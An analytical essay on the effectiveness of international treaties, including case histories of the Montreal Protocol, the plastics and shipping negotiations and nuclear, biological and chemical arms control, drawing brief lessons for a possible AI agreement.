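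CSIS suggests that a better method might be to use an instrumental variable, which changes whether countries join a treaty but has no other connection with the outcome. *Peace Rules!* (Eslava, Esteves and Rohner, 2025) uses one to study treaties and war between 1850 and 2014. Treaty-making has risen and fallen worldwide, and these swings affected some pairs of countries more than others for reasons outside their control. Surges in treaty-making made wars between strong and weak countries less likely. The method depends on the surges having affected war only through treaties, which is debatable because they may have coincided with other changes in world politics. The study also combines treaties on many subjects, so it cannot show whether arms treaties restrain arms.

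### Counting oversight in Uppsala

These studies estimate what treaties achieved, but it is simpler to count what arms control agreements contain. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of such agreements since 1817, described in its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. A group led by the conflict researcher Magnus Öberg released the first version in 2024 and a larger one in 2025. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing the database.

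One team from that event, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, where an independent body can check what states report;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but nothing binding follows;
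- no oversight.

The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements or about 50, had no oversight. New agreements with verified compliance peaked at 17 in the 1990s. The team counted none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The decline is probably real, but the exact counts may be wrong. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty appears to meet the team's definition of verified compliance, so the figure of zero for the 2000s looks too low. The team also credits independent inspection with the first American–Soviet missile agreements, although the 1972 agreement relied on each side's own satellites. Later missile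 treaties used inspectors from the rival state rather than from an independent body.

Ranking such arrangements is a matter of judgement. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 agreements on six features, including how far inspectors could go, whether they were independent and whether inspections happened automatically or only on request. Their online tool lets users change the weight of each feature and see how the rankings change.

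Wan and colleagues see the lack of oversight as a political choice that leaves agreements fragile. That may often be true, but some agreements need little oversight, such as the interwar limits on large warships. Counting agreements also gives a minor one the same weight as a major one, and it cannot show why verified agreements became rare. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the end of a brief period when rivals were vulnerable but trusted each other. Governments might equally have made agreements on the easiest subjects first, leaving those where inspection would reveal too much.

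### Clauses for leaving

Many treaties also contain clauses that permit withdrawal, which Helfer calls "pervasive". *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why these clauses might attract members, even though they seem to weaken a treaty. A state can join more safely if it knows it may leave when others do or when circumstances change. A long notice period also makes sudden exits by others less likely, an argument the paper draws partly from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

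The Paris climate agreement shows how much the length of notice can matter. Members could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, and the next administration rejoined 107 days later. When the United States gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took only a year.

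Comparing treaties with long and short notice periods would run into the selection problem again, because negotiators who fear that others will leave have more reason to demand a long period. A notice period also doesn't protect members from a state that stays in the treaty and cheats in secret.

### From many treaties to one technology

The average effect of a varied group of treaties may not match the effect of any one of them. If four treaties out of 20 halved the behaviour they targeted and the other 16 changed nothing, the average reduction would be 10 per cent. For a treaty on a new technology, the average matters less than which existing treaties it would resemble. An AI agreement would deal with both a valuable commercial product and military power, so it would fall partly in the field where treaties worked best and partly in one where they had no measurable effect.

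The size of the negotiating group gives a little more guidance. In the review, treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. Small groups may succeed because their members already agree, which would again be a selection effect. But the finding fits the models in which free riding grows with the number of countries. It is relevant to AI because few countries can train frontier systems.

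An Alva Myrdal Centre analysis (2026) from the same event found that tougher inspection did not reduce membership of arms control agreements. It warns that this may not carry over to AI because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. It notes that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay its AI law.

Statistics on an AI treaty would take years to become useful. Suppose three leading states joined one, and it cut each state's yearly chance of violation from 6.65 per cent to 1.14 per cent, as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate for nuclear weapons. If violations are independent across states and years, the chance of none in the first three years is 90 per cent. If the treaty had no effect, the chance would still be 54 per cent. Even if inspectors could detect every violation, three years without one would be only weak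 evidence that the treaty was working.

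## Case histories: treaties on industrial products

A case history of a single treaty can show who gave way, when, and on what terms, which an average over many treaties can't. People who want to show that restraint can work usually cite the Montreal Protocol. The main chemicals it covers, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were used to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs, and over $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

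When negotiations to protect the ozone layer began in 1981, nobody had measured any damage to it, and industry insisted that it had no workable replacement for most uses of the chemicals in question. The usual explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success, that the science was clear, substitutes were available and outsiders faced trade sanctions, does not fully fit these starting conditions.

### The science and the first opposition

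In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits them there and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from that light. They called for a boycott of CFC aerosols. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes an industry response that included full-page advertisements against the science, blacklisting, and a trade magazine's suggestion that the pair worked for the KGB. CFC makers were also funding research through a panel that nineteen companies had formed after a workshop DuPont called in 1972. The panel eventually spent at least $20 million.

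Aerosols were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. A few American companies, starting with SC Johnson, broke with their industry and advertised ozone-safe sprays, and almost all the others had switched by the time the US government banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in aerosols for another decade, although European companies were already selling CFC-free aerosols in the United States. The alternative propellants were cheaper to use once a factory had paid to convert, but that was evidently not enough on its own to make the European industry switch.

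Governments could not agree on limits on CFCs by March 1985, so they signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than research and further talks. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. They blamed CFCs, although they could not yet prove it.

### Why DuPont changed sides

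DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, supported an international cap on the growth of emissions in 1986 and endorsed a complete phase-out in March 1988. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the 1988 endorsement the key event in the shift towards elimination, because it split the business coalition that had been defending the 1987 limits.

One explanation, which DeSombre (2000) argues for in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, is that American producers expected stricter domestic rules and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. This fits the timing, since American companies moved before most European ones. But it does not explain why DuPont went further in 1988 than the six-month-old treaty required.

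Another explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. It had spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s, and it revived the programme in 1986. That October it announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. It needed those incentives because few customers would buy the substitutes while cheaper CFCs remained legal. An expert team convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

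Still, DuPont was taking a risk, because it did not expect to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, until the end of 1990. The market for fluorinated substitutes like DuPont's also turned out to be smaller than the CFC market suggested. Andersen and colleagues estimate that these substitutes replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15 per cent of their uses. In the rest, users switched to different technology, contained the chemicals better or did without.

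DuPont's own managers attributed the company's decision to the science. On 15 March 1988 a NASA panel published new findings suggesting that the treaty's limits were too weak, and DuPont announced its decision shortly afterwards. Falkner objects that the findings were not conclusive, and that most CFC-using industries saw the same report and went on defending the existing limits. This shows that the science was not sufficient on its own, but the panel's report is still the best explanation of the timing. The prospect of regulation and the research programme explain why DuPont was able to act on the report.

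The German producer Hoechst had even less to lose. CFCs brought in only 0.5 per cent of its turnover of about DM 40 billion, and it was already moving towards more profitable products. In 1989 it promised to stop making CFCs by 1995, and it stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company.

### Production or consumption

The European Community wanted the treaty to limit production, while the United States wanted it to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, explained in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made.

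Suppose Europe makes 100 units, uses 60 and exports 40. If a treaty halves production, Europe can keep all 50 remaining units, so its own use falls by only a sixth. Its foreign customers lose the 40 units they imported and, if they have joined the treaty, cannot expand their own production to replace them. If the treaty halves consumption instead, European use falls to 30 units, but European factories can still make 70 and export 40.

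Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission concluded over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both production and consumption. In the example, Europe could then make 50 units and use 30, leaving 20 for export. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Reinstein then had to overrule the EPA, which wanted a harder line against Europe.

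The compromise allowed companies to transfer production allowances across borders as output fell, so they could close some plants and run the others near capacity. Producers in rich countries could also exceed their limits by up to 15 per cent, mainly to supply developing countries, which would then have less reason to build their own CFC factories.

### Penalties and payments

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have gone on making refrigerators with cheap CFCs and undercut competitors who had given them up. The negotiators had South Korea particularly in mind, because it was industrialising fast and had not come to Montreal. They therefore restricted trade with outsiders in stages:

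| Trade with non-members | What the parties decided |
|---|---|
| CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) | Imports banned from 1990, exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | List of products took effect in May 1992, with import bans due within a year |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | No ban, because detection would be impossible or too expensive |

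From 1993, a member country also could not deduct exports to non-members when it calculated its own consumption, so exporters had a reason to press their customers to join. A non-member that could prove it was meeting the treaty's limits was exempt from the restrictions. Reinstein remembers only Colombia using this exemption, and he says members never had to impose the restrictions because every country eventually joined.

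A threat that works is never carried out, so its effect is hard to measure. China and India had large home markets, so they had less to fear from the threat than an exporter like South Korea. They joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching. The fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India. By November 2023 contributions had reached $5 billion, according to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

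This was cheap compared with the damage the treaty was trying to prevent. In 1997 the World Bank had $250 million of projects that would eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, at a cost of less than $5,000 a tonne. The UN Development Programme's projects cost about $7,800 per tonne of annual use.

### Tightening the limits

The 1987 treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to the end of 1995, with small exemptions for essential uses.

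The members could move this quickly because an unusual clause lets a two-thirds majority speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. Since 1990, that vote has had to include a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice the members have decided by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

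Adding new chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By late 1997 the treaty had 163 members, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment.

Panels of experts, including engineers from the companies that used the chemicals, told governments which deadlines were feasible. Industry could have exaggerated the difficulty, but competition limited that risk. An electronics company that had already found another way to clean circuit boards had no reason to claim that none existed.

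### Would it have happened anyway?

The treaty bound every industry in a member country, but industries gave up ozone-depleting chemicals at very different speeds. Electronics manufacturers had argued that they could not do without the solvent CFC-113. Then AT&T and others found replacements or changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and world consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In refrigeration and air conditioning, by contrast, use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

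Falkner concludes that the companies' choices of technology determined the pattern and speed of the phase-out more than the treaty did. Comparing the industries supports this as an explanation of why some moved faster than others, since the same treaty applied to all of them. The treaty can still explain why they all moved. AT&T announced its alternative only after governments had signed, and DuPont had let its research into substitutes lapse, then revived it when regulation looked likely.

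Some reduction in CFC use would probably have happened without a treaty, especially in the United States, which used about a third of the world's CFCs. But if the United States alone had stopped, and use elsewhere had grown by 3 per cent a year, world use would have returned to its earlier level in about 14 years. Growth might have been slower, and other governments might have passed their own laws. But refrigerators made with CFCs would still have been cheaper, so manufacturers in a country that banned CFCs would have been exposed to competition from countries that did not.

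A worldwide phase-out therefore seems unlikely without an agreement. It is harder to say which part of the agreement was responsible, and the OECD paper calls isolating the effect of the trade measures "not at all straightforward". Different parts probably mattered to different countries. The limits gave companies in rich countries a guaranteed market for substitutes, the trade restrictions deterred exporters from staying out, and the fund brought in China and India.

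### Smugglers

Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of 1995, while developing countries could continue until 2010. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The United States also taxed CFCs, and in 1995 the tax reached $5.35 a pound (nearly $12 a kilogram), on a chemical that had sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in the late 1980s. Anyone who could bring in a cylinder without paying the tax stood to make a large profit.

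Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s ranged from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. World consumption had been about a million tonnes in 1986, so smuggling offset only a small part of the reduction. DeSombre regards the black market as a side effect of the measures that made the treaty work, and one that probably would not make it fail.

Smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of the chemicals. They rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system, though they had been more willing to threaten countries outside the treaty.

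### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol gave all countries until 2010 to stop producing CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but emissions should have declined. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, although countries were reporting almost no production.

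The global measurements could show that somebody was cheating but not who. Stations in South Korea and Japan could help locate the source, because they recorded higher concentrations when the wind blew from particular regions. In 2019 another team used these records to show that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced illegal production and use to China by investigating on the ground.

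China acted against the violations, and global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 18,000 tonnes below the average for 2014–2018. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall.

The CFC-11 case is one of the clearest examples of outsiders detecting a treaty violation without inspecting a factory, but the conditions were favourable. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about half a century, so scientists can compare the amount in the atmosphere with what countries report. Even so, they published the discovery more than five years after emissions began to rise, and they traced the source of only about half of the increase, partly because many regions had no suitable monitoring station. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. Under an AI agreement, there might be only months to respond to a violation, and secret training runs leave no such trace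 in the air.

### Plastics

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Talks in Busan ended without a treaty in December 2024, and another round in Geneva collapsed in August 2025.

The main dispute over the plastics treaty is whether it should limit plastic production or only deal with waste. About 100 countries want it to address production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing countries oppose any limit. Most plastic is made from oil and gas, so a limit would reduce demand for what these countries sell. No single substitute could replace the lost business the way HFC-134a did for DuPont.

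The draft rules of procedure would allow a two-thirds vote if all efforts to reach consensus failed. Several governments, including Saudi Arabia, contested that clause in 2023, and the negotiators never settled the dispute. In practice they proceed by consensus, so opponents of a production limit can block it.

In 2026 the chair, Julio Cordano, wrote a paper to guide the negotiators. It offers wording that would exclude production, or levels of production, from the treaty, and states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Campaigners quoted in SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) called the paper a retreat. Cordano says the treaty has to be one that everybody can accept. Delegates were due to discuss the paper in December 2026, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

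The 100 countries could sign their own treaty and restrict trade in plastics with the rest. But they would then exclude some of the largest suppliers of the raw material, and might fall short of the tipping point in Barrett's model. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, had the support of most of the producers from the start.

### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, came closer to a binding rule. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft that would make ships over 5,000 gross tonnes use gradually cleaner fuel or pay for their excess emissions. PortCalls' *IMO approves draft net-zero regulations for global shipping* gives the prices as $380 a ton for the most excessive emissions and $100 a ton for other emissions above a lower threshold.

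To adopt the rules formally, the supporters needed two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant part of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. That part has 108 parties with 97 per cent of the world's merchant fleet. Under the IMO's usual procedure, an adopted rule becomes binding unless enough states object by a deadline. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reported that opponents wanted to require explicit acceptance instead. Governments could then have stopped the rules by doing nothing.

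In October 2025 Saudi Arabia called a vote to adjourn the International Maritime Organization's meeting on the net zero framework for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* notes that China and India voted for the delay and that Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. All six had supported the draft framework in April. Between April and October, the United States had threatened sanctions against countries that approved it.

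The vote on adoption was due on 4 December 2026, but the IMO did not reconvene the adjourned session. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Forcing a vote was also risky because, even if it succeeded, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing. The opponents included Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries.

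Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) finds weaker. The outline replaces the two levels of emissions target with a single one, at least at first, and leaves the numbers undecided. It would also let shipowners who miss their target invest in projects to cut emissions, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. Negotiations resume in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, with compliance starting in 2030.

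Shipowners were not the main obstacle. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, was disappointed by the delay and said the industry urgently needed certainty before investing in new ships and fuels. It also wants a single global rule to replace regional carbon charges, much as American CFC producers preferred a treaty to stricter rules at home. But DuPont made both CFCs and their substitutes, while shipowners only buy fuel. The oil-exporting states that sell it would lose from the change, and they vote at the IMO.

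### What separates the cases

| | CFCs | Plastics | Shipping fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | About 15 companies, mostly in countries that signed early | Companies in many countries, with oil exporters supplying raw material | Many oil companies, some of them state-owned |
| Substitutes | Cheap for aerosols, still in development for refrigeration | Different for each product | Scarce: biofuels made up 1.2 per cent of reported fuel in 2025 |
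| Cost to the main opponents | Small share of sales for some companies, with new products to sell instead | Lower demand for oil and gas | Lower demand for oil |
| Penalties | Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out | None agreed | American threats against countries that voted yes |

The United States also changed its position. In 1987 it was a leading supporter of the ozone treaty and argued for penalties on countries that stayed out, but in 2025 it threatened penalties against countries that wanted to go ahead. Trade threats can help either supporters or opponents of an agreement, depending on which side has the larger market.

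These cases cannot show which difference matters most, because nearly all the differences favor CFCs. CFCs had few producers, better prospects for substitutes, a modest cost and penalties for countries that stayed out of the treaty, while plastics and shipping fuel have none of these advantages. The results would look the same if any one of the four were decisive and the other three irrelevant. A fourth case would help only if it had some of these features but not others, such as a product with few makers and good substitutes but no penalty for staying out. The four features also influence one another. Governments could threaten countries outside the CFC treaty partly because so few countries made CFCs, and DuPont developed substitutes partly because it expected regulation.

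Comparisons within the ozone case are a little more informative because they hold more things constant. Aerosol makers in the United States and Europe had access to the same cheap propellants in the 1970s, but most European makers kept using CFCs until governments acted, which suggests that regulation mattered. Electronics companies and refrigerator makers faced the same treaty, and those that found alternatives moved first, which suggests that substitutes mattered too. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that members added to the treaty in 1992, was covered by the same fund as CFCs and similar trade restrictions, but rich countries gave themselves until 2005 to phase it out, with exemptions for critical uses.

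## Case histories: treaties on weapons and dual-use materials

A government that gives up a weapon has to trust that its rivals have given it up too, whereas a company that stops making CFCs can sell something else. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every other country accepted international control of nuclear technology.

### The Baruch Plan

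Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer. He had adapted it from a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report assumed inspections alone would not be enough. Under the report's plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with military uses. Its plants would be spread among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no Security Council member could veto.

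Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and uranium were the Soviet Union's only two cards. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

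An example with invented numbers shows how much the sequence could have mattered. Suppose that working international control would have been worth 2 units more to Moscow than having its own bomb, and that revealing its sites would have left it 5 units worse off if the United States then withdrew. Moscow should have accepted only if it thought the United States was at least 71 per cent likely to finish the process (5 ÷ (5 + 2)). A sequence that cut the possible loss to 1 would have lowered this threshold to 33 per cent. But if Stalin preferred having a bomb even to international control that worked, no sequence would have persuaded him to accept.

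The evidence mostly points to the last possibility. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet silence on the subject. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

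American support was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they expected the United States to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. The sequence was an obstacle, but removing it would probably not have saved the plan.

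On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked adoption. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five recognised nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, keep their weapons. The other members agreed not to acquire any. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Members without nuclear weapons also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build them.

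*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. This helps explain why the Soviet Union, now one of the privileged states, accepted in 1968 a kind of inequality it had refused in 1946. India, which was not one of those states, has always called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined.

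The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether states are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons through a system of accounts called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the state's records. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should end the year with 120 kg.

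The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For material that could go almost directly into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month, so that other governments have time to respond.

Measurement errors limit what accounts can prove. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. It could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without the figures clearly showing it, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. Accounts don't cover material that a state never declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which strengthens its powers, especially to make snap inspections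 at undeclared sites. States can choose whether to accept it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021, according to Associated Press (2025).

The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but its board of 35 states can report them to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, though any of its five permanent members can veto either.

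### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

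In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

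Safeguards worked in 1992, exposing North Korea's false declaration within months. Other governments had few good ways to respond, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and China opposed strong pressure. The 1994 deal probably delayed North Korea's weapons by keeping a reactor and a reprocessing plant idle, but after leaving the treaty, the country used the knowledge and equipment it had acquired as a member.

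### Iran, inspected and then bombed

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. The IAEA then found Iran in violation, which led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, and in exchange other countries lifted sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

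The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. The Trump administration objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, and critics feared that inspectors would miss secret work. After the United States restored sanctions, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. By late 2024 it could have enriched enough uranium for a weapon in two weeks or less, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, though building a usable warhead would probably have taken several months to more than a year.

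On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in. At that time Iran held 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. That amount contains up to 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, this stockpile probably survived the strikes, although Iranian officials said damage to their plants had stopped enrichment.

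Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal. The draft that American officials read to journalists would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In September, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that the agency had been unable to see the highly enriched uranium for more than a year, in a joint statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The agency also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared.

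The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The council passed a series of sanctions after the 2006 referral. Russia and China voted against the new referral, and *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) therefore describes council action as unlikely. In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks. He argued that the suspension was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026). The four Western governments reply that the treaty does not allow a state to suspend safeguards and that no safety reason prevents inspections.

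Eslami's argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it also fits the transparency–security trade-off, because a state that expects more air strikes has reason not to reveal where its uranium is. The strikes damaged Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also reduced what outsiders know about the material that matters most. It is too early to tell whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely.

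The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to fail when the United States abandoned it, before Iran stopped complying. Other governments may draw an uncomfortable lesson from the fact that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built weapons and has not had its nuclear sites attacked, while Iran stayed in the treaty and has had its sites attacked.

### Two bans, one with inspectors

Chemical and biological weapons make a natural comparison, because states banned both completely but sent inspectors to check only one of the bans.

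| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members must | Never develop, make or stockpile the weapons, and destroy any they have | Do the same, and never use them |
| Checks | Voluntary reports, consultation, complaints to the Security Council | Compulsory declarations, routine inspections, inspections on demand |
| Organisation | A support office of a few people | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own inspectors |
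| Best-known violator | Soviet Union | Syria |

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme as the treaty took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant.

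The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, followed him to the West in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a similar programme until he visited American sites in 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. Inspections might therefore have exposed the Soviet programme and weakened one motive for it, although the Soviet military had other motives and might have hidden the work anyway.

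In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to give the convention some means of verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would make short visits to a random selection of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had lobbied for years against routine visits to plants that were not suspected of violations. A company's most valuable secrets can include the strain of microbe it uses and how it grows that strain, and an inspector could learn both from one sample and a look at the equipment.

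The government also had secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial parts and had been working on a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, both to study possible threats. Officials considered this work legal, but inspectors from a rival state might have disagreed.

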